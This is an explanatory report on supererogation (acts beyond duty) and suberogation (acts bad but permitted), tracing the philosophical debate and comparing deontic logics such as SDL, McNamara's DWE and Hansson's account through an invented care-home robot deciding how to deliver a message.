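# Supererogation and suberogation in the norms of robots and software agents

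## Acts beyond duty and acts that are bad but allowed

In ethics, supererogation means going beyond the call of duty. A supererogatory act is good and praiseworthy but not required, and nobody deserves blame for not doing it. Donating a kidney to a stranger is a standard example, and helping a neighbour carry a sofa upstairs may be a humbler one. Some philosophers also believe in a counterpart, suberogation, which covers acts that are bad or blameworthy but permitted. Both categories matter for the design of robots and software agents (programs that act on somebody's behalf), because a rulebook that lists only what a machine must, may and must not do has no separate entry for either.

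The word "supererogation" comes from the Latin for paying out more than is due, and it first appears in the Latin New Testament, in the parable of the Good Samaritan. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supererogation* (2002) recounts, Catholic theologians built a doctrine on the idea, distinguishing precepts, which bind every Christian, from counsels such as poverty and chastity, which the Church recommended to those who sought perfection. The Church held that the saints had done more than their own salvation required, and that it could use their surplus merit to remit the sins of others. Luther and Calvin attacked both the resulting trade in indulgences and the doctrine itself, arguing that nobody does even all that God requires, so nobody has surplus merit. Interest in the subject then faded until 1958, when J. O. Urmson's essay "Saints and Heroes" revived it among secular philosophers.

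### Urmson's complaint

Urmson objected to the habit of sorting all acts into three kinds, and a few terms help explain his objection. An act is *required* if it would be wrong not to do it, and *forbidden* if it would be wrong to do it. It is *permitted* if it is not forbidden, so whatever is required is also permitted. An act that is neither required nor forbidden is *optional*. These terms are *deontic*, meaning that they concern what is required, permitted or forbidden.

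An *indifferent* act has no moral significance. In *Heroic Supererogation*, the philosopher Alfred Archer gives the example of choosing mint over vanilla ice cream, alongside paying one's taxes as an example of a duty and lying as an example of a wrong. All indifferent acts are optional, but some optional acts do have moral significance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* notes that writers have regularly treated the two as the same.

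Urmson imagined a squad of soldiers practising with live hand grenades. A grenade slips from one man's hand and rolls close to the group, and one of the soldiers throws himself on it, dying to shield the others. Archer sets out Urmson's two reasons for denying that this was the soldier's duty. First, duties are things that people can demand of one another, and nobody could reasonably have demanded this of him. Second, people who fail in a duty are open to blame, and nobody could have blamed him if he had stayed where he was.

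The second case is a doctor who volunteers to treat the sick in a city stricken by plague. Nobody could reproach doctors elsewhere for not going. Urmson also described a doctor who already has patients in such a city and stays with them when most others would flee. On Urmson's view, this doctor is also heroic, but is doing a duty. The threefold division can therefore account for this doctor, but not for the volunteer and the soldier, who do something admirable that no duty requires.

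Accounts of Urmson differ on what the middle of the three classes contains, and this affects how serious the problem is. If the classes are duties, wrongs and *indifferent* acts, the division is incomplete, because the soldier's act belongs to none of them. If the classes are required, forbidden and *optional*, every act belongs to one of them, and the soldier's is optional. *'Saints and Heroes'*, a 1982 reply by Elizabeth Pybus that reused Urmson's title, reports a version of the complaint that applies even to this second reading. On this version, calling the soldier's act permissible is true but inadequate, since it leaves out that he deserves moral praise and puts him in the same class as the man choosing an ice cream. An earlier reply, *Professor Urmson on 'Saints and Heroes'* (1963), defended the threefold division and objected that Urmson had stated it in a needlessly implausible form.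 But even the more charitable version leaves out a distinction that people make all the time when they talk about morality.

Pybus denied that any supererogatory acts exist. She argued that sincere moral praise commits the person who gives it to the view that people ought to be like the one praised. Anyone who admires the soldier's courage must therefore think that everybody ought to be as brave as they can be in whatever they find hard. An agoraphobe who does an elderly neighbour's shopping may be showing as much courage as the soldier. Pybus did not claim that everyone should jump on grenades or leave for plague cities, and she pointed out that it would be useless or harmful if they did. The duty she defends is to be a certain kind of person and to act accordingly. This is compatible with saying that the soldier did not have to jump on the grenade.

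The category also includes acts well short of heroism. Urmson wrote that a person can go just beyond duty by being slightly more generous, helpful or forgiving than fair dealing demands. Philosophers disagree about whether such small favours deserve the same name as the soldier's sacrifice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy favours a narrow use of "supererogation", arguing that a wide one loses sight of the special moral merit that made the category worth having. Urmson himself later warned against using the word as a blanket term. Machines that fetch things, give reminders and carry messages are likely to face the small cases.

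### The mirror image

In 1963 the philosopher Roderick Chisholm proposed a more general scheme, which classifies any act by whether it is good or bad to do and whether it is good or bad to leave undone. Each of the three traditional classes is one combination of answers. The act of Urmson's soldier is an example of a fourth. The symmetry of the scheme suggests a fifth, for acts that are bad but allowed, which Chisholm called "offence" and later writers call suberogation.

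| Doing it | Leaving it undone | Usual name | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Bad | Required | Keeping a promise |
| Neither good nor bad | Neither good nor bad | Indifferent | Choosing mint over vanilla |
| Bad | Good | Forbidden | Lying |
| Good | Not bad | Supererogatory | Throwing oneself on the grenade |
| Bad | Not good | Suberogatory | Taking the window seat |

Julia Driver's 1992 paper "The Suberogatory" gave the category its present name and most of its best-known examples, including the window seat, which Atkins and Nance retell in *Defending the Suberogatory* (2015). You board a train and would like to sit by the window, but if you take that seat, a happy couple will be unable to sit together. Giving it up would be supererogatory. You are within your rights to take it, but doing so still seems worse than neutral. Driver defines suberogatory acts as "bad to do, but not forbidden".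 It is disputed whether any such acts exist, since a critic can answer that each supposed example is either harmless or, once somebody fills in the details, plainly wrong.

### Requirement, value and praise

The words "good" and "bad" in that table have several meanings. "Good to do" might mean that the act has a good result or that it reflects well on the person who does it, but neither means that the act is required.

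The deontic question about an act is whether the agent was required to do it, free to do it or forbidden to do it. A second question, about value, is how good the outcome is compared with the outcomes of the agent's other options. A third is whether the agent deserves praise or blame, which depends on her motives, intentions and character as well as on what she did. Philosophers call this third kind of evaluation *aretaic*, from the Greek word for excellence or virtue. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy groups the second and third questions as the "axiological" side of morality, which covers both good states of affairs and good people, but they need to be kept separate here.

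Paul McNamara's *Supererogation, Inside and Out* describes two cases in which someone does more good than duty requires but deserves no praise. In the first, a passer-by rescues an infant from a burning building because he believes the infant's diaper contains plans for blowing up a school bus, and he wants to use them. In the second, a Pharisee who makes a policy of doing the bare minimum has agreed to supply 14 pounds of wheat to a man who needs it, but he misremembers the figure and hands over 15. He has no wicked motive, but he would have kept the extra pound had he known.

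McNamara concludes that being *beyond the call* and being supererogatory are distinct, though philosophers tend to treat them as one idea. An act is beyond the call if it is permitted and better than the least one may do. It is also supererogatory only if the agent deserves praise for it. Before a person acts, an onlooker who knows nothing about her motives can usually tell that an option would be more than she has to do. To say that taking it would be supererogatory, the onlooker needs some confidence that she wouldn't be taking it for the worst of reasons.

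Acts that duty requires can also earn great praise, as when the doctor stays with the plague patients. Atkins and Nance report Driver's example of a soldier who refuses under torture to reveal where his comrades are. He is doing his duty, and he deserves more praise than many people whose acts count as supererogatory.

The main theoretical puzzle about going beyond duty is why the morally best act is not always required. If it were, no act could be better than duty, and supererogation would be impossible. Archer describes the most popular solution, which is that the agent's own interests limit what morality can require. If the soldier could have saved his comrades at no risk to himself, he would plausibly have been required to. The risk makes the act optional. Other philosophers hold that some moral reasons favour an act but can never make it a duty. Whichever answer is right, a supererogatory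 act has to be better than something else the agent could permissibly have done at the time. It need not be better than every act of duty, since saving a life is sometimes required and a small favour is sometimes supererogatory.

### A robot with a message to deliver

An invented case makes these distinctions simple enough for a formal system to handle. A robot in a care home has to tell a resident that lunch has been moved to a later time. It can text her, phone her, or go to her room and tell her in person.

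A phone call is better than a text, and a visit is better still. She may not see a text for some time. A call reaches her at once and lets her ask a question, and a visit also lets the robot make sure that she has understood. All three are acceptable, with the text as the minimum, but telling nobody is forbidden. For simplicity, suppose that the robot will use only one method, can use any of the three, and has nothing more urgent to do.

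In deontic terms, the robot is required to tell the resident, but it may choose how. The text, the phone call and the visit are each optional, but none is indifferent, because it matters to the resident which one the robot picks. The call and the visit go beyond duty because they are better than the text. The text and the call are *permissibly suboptimal*, meaning permitted but less than the best the robot may do. The call can be both because it is better than the text and worse than the visit.

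How the robot can use these facts depends on its *norm representation*, the form in which it stores what it must, may or should do. This could be a list of written rules, a set of labels attached to actions, or constraints that its planning software has to satisfy. Suppose the representation has only three labels, "must", "may" and "must not". Telling the resident by one of the three methods gets the label "must", and telling nobody gets "must not". Texting, phoning and visiting each get "may". These labels are all correct, but they don't distinguish between the three methods.

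Urmson's complaint has practical consequences. If texting uses the least battery, a robot that chooses among permitted actions by battery use will text the resident every day, and nothing in its rules will count against this. Nor can it use those rules to explain to a member of staff why a visit would have been better. Changing the label for the visit from "may" to "must" would make the phone call a violation as serious as telling nobody, even on a day when the robot has thirty residents to inform before noon. Changing the label for texting to "must not" would raise the minimum from a text to a call, but the call and the visit would still have the same label. Either change would alter the robot's duty, which doesn't help a designer who only wanted to record that some ways of doing the duty are better than others.

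Even a representation that recorded the order of the three methods would not show whether anyone deserves praise or blame. Suppose the robot goes to the resident's room only because its charging point is in the same corridor. She still gets the best of the three options, and the visit goes as far beyond duty as before. Whether anyone deserves credit for it is a separate question, as it was with the man who carried the infant out of the fire.

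## Why standard deontic logic has no place for either category

The three labels in the care-home robot's rulebook correspond closely to standard deontic logic (SDL). SDL is the best-known system of deontic logic, the branch of logic that studies which statements about duty and permission follow from which others.

SDL adds one operator, OB, to the ordinary logic of "and", "or", "not" and "if". OB*p* means that it is obligatory, or required, that *p*, where *p* can be any statement, such as "the robot tells the resident". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the following axioms and rules:

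- Every tautology of ordinary logic is an axiom.
- OB(*p* → *q*) → (OB*p* → OB*q*). Suppose it is required that if the robot tells the resident, it gives her the new time. If it is also required to tell her, then it is required to give her the new time.
- OB*p* → ¬OB¬*p*. Obligations never conflict, so if *p* is required, its opposite is not.
- From *p* and *p* → *q*, infer *q*.
- If *p* is a theorem, so is OB*p*. Logical truths therefore count as obligatory, which is a technical convenience that few logicians defend as a claim about duty.

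Logicians define the other deontic terms from OB. Something is permitted (PE*p*) if its opposite is not required (¬OB¬*p*), forbidden, or impermissible (IM*p*), if its opposite is required (OB¬*p*), and optional (OP*p*) if neither it nor its opposite is required (¬OB*p* & ¬OB¬*p*).

These definitions guarantee that everything is required, optional or forbidden: OB*p* ∨ OP*p* ∨ IM*p*. Written in terms of OB, the formula has the form "A, or neither A nor B, or B", which is true whatever A and B are. The axiom against conflicts ensures that nothing belongs to two classes at once. The result is the threefold division that Urmson attacked, if we read its middle class as the optional acts.

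### The robot's options in SDL

Logicians interpret these formulas using possible worlds, which are complete ways things might go. A world is acceptable if everything required happens in it, and SDL assumes that there is always at least one acceptable world. *p* is required if it is true in all the acceptable worlds, permitted if it is true in at least one, and forbidden if it is true in none. It is optional if it is true in some acceptable worlds and false in others.

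The care-home case needs three acceptable worlds, one for each way of telling the resident. A world in which the robot tells nobody is not acceptable.

| Statement | Text world | Phone world | Visit world | Status in SDL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The robot tells the resident | True | True | True | Required |
| The robot texts her | True | False | False | Optional |
| The robot phones her | False | True | False | Optional |
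| The robot visits her | False | False | True | Optional |
| The robot tells nobody | False | False | False | Forbidden |

Each of these verdicts is right, but SDL cannot express that the visit is better than the text. If "texts" and "visits" are swapped throughout any true formula about what is required or permitted in this example, the new formula is also true, because the swap does not change the set of acceptable worlds. So no formula of this kind can be true of the visit and false of the text.

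SDL also treats trivial matters as optional. McNamara, in *Praise, Blame, Obligation, and DWE*, describes a person who has to pass on delicate information by email, by phone or face to face, and adds that it makes no moral difference whether this person carries a pen. For the robot, a similarly trivial matter might be the colour of its status light. If the light is blue in some acceptable worlds and green in others, then "the light is blue" is optional in SDL, just as "the robot visits her" is.

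SDL also cannot express some ordinary advice. A nurse might say that the robot may text the resident but ought to visit her. If OB stands for "ought", the second half is OB*v*, where *v* is "the robot visits her". The first half implies that the robot may skip the visit, which is PE¬*v*. But PE¬*v* is by definition equivalent to ¬OB*v*, so the nurse has contradicted herself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy derives the same contradiction from the remark that you can skip a meeting although you ought to attend. Reading OB as "must" removes the contradiction, since the robot doesn't have to visit, but it leaves SDL with no symbol for "ought". SDL also has no symbol for "the least the robot can do".

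For this reason, SDL cannot express either supererogation or suberogation. Calling the visit beyond the call of duty requires comparing it with the minimum, and calling the text permissibly suboptimal requires comparing it with the best option. SDL also has no symbols for praise and blame.

### Treating the best as the duty

An obvious repair is to rank the worlds from worse to better. Logicians have done this for decades, but usually to work out which worlds are acceptable. The usual rule is that only the best worlds are acceptable, so *p* is required if it is true in all of them.

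Suppose telling nobody has a value of 0, the text 1, the phone call 2 and the visit 3. The world with the visit is the best one, so only the visit is permitted.

| Option | Value | If all three methods are acceptable | If only the best is acceptable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tell nobody | 0 | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Text | 1 | Optional | Forbidden |
| Phone | 2 | Optional | Forbidden |
| Visit | 3 | Optional | Required |

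The ranking contains the information that was missing before, but the rule uses it to raise the robot's duty to the best option. The visit is now the duty, so it cannot go beyond duty, and the text is no longer permitted.

An act goes beyond the call of duty only if the agent could permissibly have done something worse. If only the best worlds are acceptable, all acceptable worlds are equally good, so the agent may never do anything worse. This also rules out permissibly suboptimal acts, so Driver's train passenger does something forbidden by taking the window seat. Two acts can still both be optional, but only if they tie for best. As McNamara puts the general problem in *Doing Well Enough*, the traditional framework cannot distinguish what morality demands from what it recommends.

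Goble (2003), in *Preference Semantics for Deontic Logic Part I*, showed that a semantics based on ranked worlds yields exactly the theorems of SDL, provided that the ranking is transitive and covers every pair of worlds. The semantics of acceptable worlds yields the same theorems. A logician can therefore accept all of SDL and still hold that some acceptable worlds are better than others. This is easy to miss because, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Deontic Logic*, writers often call the acceptable worlds "ideal".

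"Ideal" and "best" are ambiguous. The logicians Kanger and Anderson each proposed defining duty in terms of necessity. In Kanger's version, *p* is required if, necessarily, *p* is true whenever all normative demands are met. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers replacing "all normative demands are met" with "ideal circumstances obtain", and raises the question of whether such circumstances would be ideal only in meeting demands or also in supererogatory ways. The robot's options raise the same question. If "best" means "best at meeting demands", the text, the call and the visit tie, since each fully discharges the duty to tell the resident. All three are then permitted, as they should be, but the ranking no longer shows that the visit is better. If "best" means "best for the resident", the ranking shows this, but the text becomes forbidden. A single ranking cannot give both results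 if only the top-ranked options are permitted.

Dropping the assumption that some world is best does not help. Suppose every extra minute the robot spent with the resident made the visit better, without limit. Logicians have a rule for such cases, on which *p* is required if it is true in every world from some point in the ranking upwards. Staying for exactly ten minutes would then be forbidden, because the robot stays longer in every world above a certain point. The same is true of any other length, so the robot would have to stay longer than any time it could choose. McNamara rejects both this rule and the simpler one, and interprets duty in terms of what is acceptable.

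Linguists who study the word "should" face the same difficulty. Oshima, in *On Supererogation*, points out that the major accounts allow a bad inference. Suppose the robot should tell the resident about lunch, and telling her and staying for a chat would be better than telling her and leaving. These accounts then imply that the robot should stay for a chat. Oshima proposes that "should" refers to what is needed to make the situation good enough. Telling the resident is needed for that and staying to chat isn't, so the robot should tell her but needn't stay.

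### Whether SDL rules supererogation out

Some philosophers have made the stronger charge that deontic logic implies that supererogatory acts do not exist. They start from a theorem of SDL that every act is required, forbidden or in a third class, and they take the third class to contain only matters of indifference. The act of Urmson's soldier belongs to none of the three classes, so they conclude that if the theorem is true, no such act can exist.

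McNamara replies that this confuses the optional with the indifferent, and he blames logicians as well as their critics. Logicians who named the condition ¬OB*p* & ¬OB¬*p* almost always called it "indifferent". With that definition, "everything is required, forbidden or indifferent" is a theorem of SDL. But "indifferent" here means only "neither required nor forbidden", which is true of the soldier's act. The argument works only if the word also has its ordinary, stronger meaning.

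McNamara uses the name Strong Exhaustion for the ordinary-language claim that everything is required, forbidden or *fully* indifferent. In the version he sets out here, an option is fully indifferent if it is optional and neither taking it nor leaving it reflects well or badly on the agent. Strong Exhaustion therefore amounts to the claim that whatever is optional is fully indifferent, which McNamara calls Moral Rigor. This rules out supererogation. It also rules out suberogation, because a blameworthy but permitted act would be optional without being fully indifferent.

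SDL does not imply Strong Exhaustion. The soldier's situation can be modeled with two acceptable worlds, one in which he throws himself on the grenade and one in which he stays where he is. All the axioms of SDL hold, and his act is optional because it happens in only one of the acceptable worlds. We can add that the act reflects very well on him without contradicting any theorem of SDL, because SDL has no vocabulary for how acts reflect on people. Strong Exhaustion is then false in this situation, even though every theorem of SDL is true.

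Deriving Strong Exhaustion from standard deontic logic requires an added moral premise. Pybus at least argued for such a premise, based on what people commit themselves to when they offer sincere praise. The logic cannot settle whether her argument is right.

McNamara's reply shows that the axioms of SDL do not rule out going beyond duty, but two complaints remain. The milder one, which Pybus reported, is that SDL cannot express what distinguishes the soldier's act from carrying a pen. The other is that going beyond duty does become impossible under a semantics that ranks worlds by goodness and counts only the best as acceptable. Whether morality requires the best act is an ethical question, and a designer who adopts this semantics assumes that it does without arguing for it.

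### Two logics for artificial agents

Some recently proposed logics for artificial agents are much more sophisticated than SDL, since they represent what an agent knows or believes and what it can do, but they still derive duties from the best available action.

Ramírez Abarca and Broersen (2021) present *A Deontic Stit Logic Based on Beliefs and Expected Utility* as a contribution to testing the ethical behaviour of AI with automated proof and model-checking. Their system is a stit logic, named after the phrase "seeing to it that", which represents an agent's choices as branches in time. It assigns each complete course of events a number for its moral value. The agent's beliefs supply probabilities, and the agent ought to bring about whatever all the actions with the highest expected value have in common.

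In their example, an anaesthetist reads a chart that wrongly shows that her patient has an empty stomach. She gives the anaesthetic, and the patient dies. Giving it is worth 1 if the patient has fasted and −1 if the patient has eaten, and refusing is worth 0. She thinks it much more likely that the patient has fasted, so giving the anaesthetic has the higher expected value. By her beliefs she ought to give it, but in fact she ought not to. This difference is a reason to excuse her, and the logic is well suited to expressing it.

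It is less well suited to the care-home robot. If the robot knows how each method will turn out, and the values are again 0, 1, 2 and 3, it ought to visit. Ramírez Abarca and Broersen have three ought operators, one based on the facts, one on the agent's knowledge and one on its beliefs, and all three give this result. If we define permission as in SDL, the text and the call are forbidden. Under the belief-based ought, an action can be optional only if it ties with another for the highest expected value.

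The other operators allow one further kind of freedom. If the anaesthetist does not know whether the patient has eaten, she cannot say that either choice is at least as good as the other in every case, so the knowledge-based ought requires neither. This freedom comes from her ignorance and differs from the freedom to do a good thing that nobody could demand.

*From Actions to Obligations* (Cignarale, 2026) proposed Deontic Action Model Logic (DAML) for autonomous agents that have to choose under uncertainty. The agent simulates each available action and averages the desirability of the worlds it would then consider possible. It ought to perform an action if no alternative has a higher average.

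Cignarale tests the logic on a well-known puzzle. Ten miners are trapped together in one of two shafts, nobody knows which, and a flood is coming. Blocking the right shaft saves all ten and blocking the wrong one saves none, for an average of five. Blocking neither saves nine for certain, so the agent ought to block neither. A rule based on the best possible outcome would not give this sensible answer, since the best outcome is to save all ten.

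For the robot, however, DAML again yields only an obligation to visit. In the paper's second example, a hospital worker, Bethany, knows about a patient's allergy and has to decide whether to tell her colleague. This resembles the care-home case, but Bethany can only tell her colleague or do nothing, so there are no better and worse ways of telling.

Ties have a stranger effect in DAML than in the stit logic. Suppose a phone call were just as good as a visit, with both at 3. In the stit logic, the robot ought to do one or the other and may choose which. In DAML, both actions meet the condition for an obligation, so the robot ought to phone and ought to visit, though it can use only one method. In SDL, equally good options like these would clearly be optional. Cignarale accepts that several obligations, even conflicting ones, can hold at once, and leaves it to others to resolve them.

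Neither paper adds a category for good optional acts. The stit logic has operators for knowledge, belief, agency and three kinds of ought, but none for the least an agent may do. DAML has a single ought, and its author leaves permissions and prohibitions to future work. These gaps limit what a designer can do with the logics as they stand, but they are not an objection to the logics' treatment of uncertainty, since neither paper was about supererogation.

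Reading these oughts as recommendations would make "The robot ought to visit" true and harmless, as it was when the nurse said it, but the designer would still need a way to state the robot's duty. A robot that texts the resident and one that tells her nothing both fail to follow the recommendation. Their values, 1 and 0, rank the text higher but don't determine whether the line between acceptable and unacceptable conduct falls between 0 and 1 or, say, between 1 and 2. Because the ranking can't supply that line, McNamara's own logic, DWE, starts with a set of acceptable worlds and ranks the worlds inside it.

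## Ranking the acceptable options

McNamara developed the logic DWE ("Doing Well Enough") in the late 1980s and the 1990s. His survey *Logics for Supererogation and Allied Normative Concepts* (2021) describes it as the first framework designed for supererogation and related ideas to have a full formal semantics.

In DWE, as in SDL, the set of acceptable worlds determines what is required, permitted and forbidden. Ranking those worlds doesn't change anyone's duties, so DWE can rank the visit above the text without making the visit compulsory or the text wrong.

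### Four operators

DWE adds four operators to ordinary logic. A *level*, in what follows, is a group of acceptable worlds that are equally good.

- OB*p*: it is obligatory that *p*. This holds if *p* is true in every acceptable world.
- MI*p*: the minimum involves *p*. This holds if *p* is true in every world at the lowest level.
- MA*p*: the maximum involves *p*. This holds if *p* is true in every world at the highest level.
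- IN*p*: it is indifferent that *p*. This holds if every level contains a world where *p* is true and a world where it is false.

In everyday terms, OB corresponds to "must", MA to "ought" and MI to "the least one can do". Permission, prohibition and optionality have the same definitions as in SDL.

The care-home robot needs three levels, with the text at the bottom, the phone call in the middle and the visit at the top. Suppose each level contains two worlds, one where the robot's status light is blue and one where it is green. The robot tells the resident in all six worlds, so it must tell her. It texts her in both worlds at the lowest level, so the least it can do is text. It visits her in both worlds at the highest level, so it ought to visit. The light is blue in one world at each level, so its colour is indifferent. "The light is blue" and "the robot visits her" had the same status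 in SDL, but here their statuses differ.

The nurse's advice also becomes consistent. "The robot may text her but ought to visit her" implies PE¬*v* & MA*v*, where *v* is "the robot visits her". Both parts are true because the robot doesn't visit her in some acceptable worlds but does in all the best ones.

Much of McNamara's case for this structure comes from ordinary speech. A driver who hears "you ought to take this exit" will assume that another exit would do, and may reasonably complain if none would. A deadline is a time by which something must happen, and "ought" would be too weak. Laws often use "must" and "may" but seldom "ought", which McNamara explains by saying that the law separates acceptable from unacceptable conduct without ranking what is acceptable. The robot's three-label rulebook has the same limitation. The phrase "the least you can do" also suggests a ranking, with a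 lowest acceptable option and possibly better ones above it.

The definitions above are slightly simplified, because they assume that the ranking has a top and a bottom. In the official semantics, MA*p* is true if *p* is true in some acceptable world and in every acceptable world at least as good as that one. MI*p* is true if *p* is true in some acceptable world and in every acceptable world no better than that one. These conditions also cover the visit that gets better with every extra minute and so has no best length. The maximum excludes a stay of any exact length, but no such stay is forbidden.

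### The axioms

DWE keeps the tautologies of ordinary logic and SDL's two rules of inference. It also has the following six axioms:

1. X(*p* → *q*) → (X*p* → X*q*), where X is OB, MI or MA. For example, if the least the robot can do involves texting, and also involves giving the new time if it texts, then it involves giving the new time.
2. OB*p* → (MI*p* & MA*p*). Whatever is required is part of both the minimum and the maximum.
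3. (MI*p* ∨ MA*p*) → PE*p*. Whatever the minimum or the maximum involves is permitted.
4. IN*p* → IN¬*p*. If it is indifferent that the light is blue, it is indifferent that it isn't.
5. IN*p* → (¬MI*p* & ¬MA*p*). Neither the minimum nor the maximum involves anything indifferent.
6. (OB(*p* → *q*) & OB(*q* → *r*) & IN*p* & IN*r*) → IN*q*. Whatever lies logically between two indifferent things is indifferent. If it is indifferent whether the light is dark blue, and indifferent whether it is blue or green, then it is indifferent whether it is blue.

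Axioms 2 and 3 together yield OB*p* → PE*p*, which is SDL's ban on conflicting duties. All the theorems of SDL hold for OB and, as McNamara notes, for MI and MA. *Supererogation in Deontic Logic* (Mares and McNamara, 1997) proves that a formula is a theorem of DWE exactly when it is true in every model of this kind.

McNamara defines two further operators. An act is beyond the call (BC) if it is permitted but the minimum excludes it, and permissibly suboptimal (PS) if it is permitted but the maximum excludes it:

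- BC*p* = PE*p* & MI¬*p*
- PS*p* = PE*p* & MA¬*p*

Visiting is beyond the call because the robot may visit but does not do so in the lowest worlds. Texting is permissibly suboptimal because the robot may text but does not do so in the highest worlds. Phoning is both, because the robot may phone but does not do so in either the lowest or the highest worlds.

Urmson's complaint about the optional and the indifferent can now be answered with a short proof that everything beyond the call is optional but not indifferent. If *p* is beyond the call, then MI¬*p* is true, so ¬*p* is permitted by axiom 3. Since *p* is permitted too, it is optional. But *p* cannot be indifferent, because ¬*p* would then also be indifferent by axiom 4, and by axiom 5 the minimum would not involve ¬*p*, which contradicts MI¬*p*.

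### From three positions to twelve

SDL allows a statement three positions: required, optional or forbidden. DWE allows twelve, and ten of them are subdivisions of the optional.

The minimum and the maximum can each involve *p*, exclude it (by involving ¬*p*) or do neither, which gives nine combinations. Three of these split in two. If the minimum and the maximum both involve *p*, it may be required or optional. If both exclude *p*, it may be forbidden or optional. If neither one involves or excludes *p*, it may be indifferent or not. The table gives an example of each position, using the robot's three methods and its status light. All its entries are optional except the two marked "required" and "forbidden".

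| | Maximum involves it | Maximum does neither | Maximum excludes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Minimum involves it** | Tells her (required); doesn't phone her | Texts her or shows a blue light | Texts her |
| **Minimum does neither** | Visits her or shows a blue light | Shows a blue light (indifferent); phones her or shows a blue light | Texts her while showing a blue light |
| **Minimum excludes it** | Visits her | Visits her while showing a blue light | Phones her; tells nobody (forbidden) |

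Telling nobody is forbidden. Every other option in the bottom row is beyond the call, and every other option in the right-hand column is permissibly suboptimal.

Some of these examples are contrived. A designer would rarely need the description "phones her or shows a blue light", but it shows why indifference needs its own operator. The statement is not indifferent, because it is true in every world at the middle level. A definition of indifference in terms of the minimum and the maximum alone would wrongly count it as indifferent, because neither settles whether it is true.

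### Starting from good and bad

Thirty years earlier, Chisholm had tried to accommodate supererogation without using a minimum. His 1963 paper, "Supererogation and Offence", takes only good and bad as basic ideas.

Chisholm was responding to the Austrian philosopher Alexius Meinong, who held that whatever is meritorious to do is an offence to leave undone, and that whatever is an offence to do is meritorious to leave undone. Chisholm thought this plainly wrong. Winning by nearly cheating may be an offence, but not winning that way is hardly supererogatory. He therefore insisted that the value of doing an act does not determine the value of not doing it.

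Doing an act and not doing it can each be good, bad or neither, which gives nine classes. Five of them appear in the table of Chisholm's scheme near the start of this report. Two more cover omissions. Not doing something can be good although doing it is not bad, as when someone does not collect a small debt, or bad although doing it is not good, as when someone fails to return a greeting. In the last two classes, doing the act and not doing it are both good or both bad. Chisholm called these acts "totally supererogatory" and "totally offensive", and later writers have mostly ignored them.

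McNamara's most damaging objection is to the definition of supererogation, which says that a supererogatory act is good to do and neither good nor bad to leave undone. Suppose you must give $25 to one of several people and you choose Jones. Giving Jones the money is good. Not giving it to him is not bad, since you could give it to someone else, and not good, since you could give it to nobody. The gift to Jones is therefore supererogatory under this definition, even though you gave exactly what you owed.

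The robot's text message also meets the definition. Texting is good because it gets the news to the resident. Not texting is neither bad, because the robot might phone instead, nor good, because it might tell nobody. The text, the phone call and the visit are all supererogatory under this scheme, so it cannot distinguish the minimum from anything above it. DWE avoids this result. The minimum includes the text, so texting is not beyond the call of duty. The gift to Jones is not beyond it either, since some of the worlds at the lowest level contain the gift.

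Chisholm's definition of duty also has a problem. It makes an act obligatory if it is good to do and bad not to do. In McNamara's example, a stranger asks you for complicated directions when you are in a great hurry. Helping would be somewhat good and refusing somewhat bad, but refusing might still be permitted. If so, duty can't be defined by good and bad alone, and a logic needs a separate concept of what is required.

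In 1966 Chisholm and Ernest Sosa replaced the two basic ideas with one, the relation of being intrinsically preferable. They used it to define good and bad so that doing an act and not doing it cannot both be good or both be bad. This removed the "totally supererogatory" and "totally offensive" classes and left seven. They might have used the relation to rank the permitted options, but they kept the earlier definitions of duty and supererogation in terms of good and bad. McNamara concludes that their system faces the same main objections, and it would still class the text as supererogatory.

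### Better ways of doing one's duty

In "Representing Supererogation" (2013), Sven Ove Hansson instead starts with obligation and a "better than" relation between descriptions of actions. For him, an act is supererogatory only in relation to a particular duty.

He motivates this with a trivial example. Suppose you must visit someone to apologise, and you step into her flat with your left foot first. Doing so is good, since it is a way of apologising, and it is not required, since you could have led with your right. But nobody would say that you had gone beyond your duty, so being good and not required is not enough to make an act supererogatory.

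On Hansson's definition, *p* is supererogatory relative to *q* if:

- doing *p* entails doing *q*,
- *q* is obligatory,
- *p* is optional, and
- *p* is better than doing *q* without *p*.

Entering with the left foot fails the last condition because it is no better than entering with the right. The robot's visit meets all the conditions, since visiting the resident entails telling her, which is obligatory, while the visit itself is optional and better than telling her in some other way.

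The phone call is harder to classify. To apply the last condition, we compare phoning with telling her without phoning, which means texting or visiting. A text is worse than a call and a visit is better, so the answer depends on the value of "texts or visits". McNamara argues that Hansson's definition makes sense only if an obligatory act has the same value as the least good permitted way of doing it. If we value "texts or visits" the same way, it has the value of the text, so the call is supererogatory.

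Hansson also defines a negative counterpart, the *substandard* act, by reversing the comparison, so that doing *q* without *p* is better than *p*. The call cannot be both supererogatory and substandard relative to the same duty, because it would have to be both better and worse than telling her without phoning. DWE can describe the call as above the minimum and below the maximum because it compares the call with each separately.

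Hansson's approach has an advantage for a robot with many tasks, since it records which duty the robot has exceeded, whereas DWE has one minimum for everything the robot does. But Hansson's definition gives no general sense in which an act is supererogatory, since the same act may exceed one duty and not another. He considers this objection himself. It is also less clear how the definition applies to someone who donates a kidney to a stranger, because there is no obvious duty that the donation is a better way of fulfilling.

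### Where the line of acceptability falls

DWE does not determine which worlds are acceptable. A designer who thinks a text is not good enough can remove the text worlds from the acceptable set, and the phone call becomes the minimum. All the axioms hold either way.

It may be tempting to fix the set with a single cut-off, so that everything at least as good as some minimum is acceptable. Wessels (2015), in *Beyond the Call of Duty*, argues that this fails for some choices. In her example, a donor can save lives as follows:

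| Donation | Lives saved |
|---|---|
| €0 | 0 |
| €50 | 1 |
| €5,000 | 100 |
| €10,000 | 101 |
| €10,050 | 200 |

Suppose that the donor must give at least €50, that giving €5,000 or more goes beyond duty, and that anyone giving that much would hardly notice another €50. Wessels claims that giving exactly €10,000 is then wrong, because €50 more would save 99 more people. Yet giving €5,000 is permitted, even though it does less good than giving €10,000. She calls such a case a "supererogation hole".

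One might object that someone who gives €10,000 does not belong in the same category as someone who gives nothing. Wessels replies that impermissible acts vary enormously in seriousness, from pinching your brother for no reason to killing a hundred people.

Her example does not refute DWE, because DWE's formal semantics ranks only acceptable worlds. A modeller who agrees with her can exclude the €10,000 world from the acceptable set and keep the worlds on either side of it. The modeller would have to do this by hand, though, since the logic provides no way to derive the exclusion.

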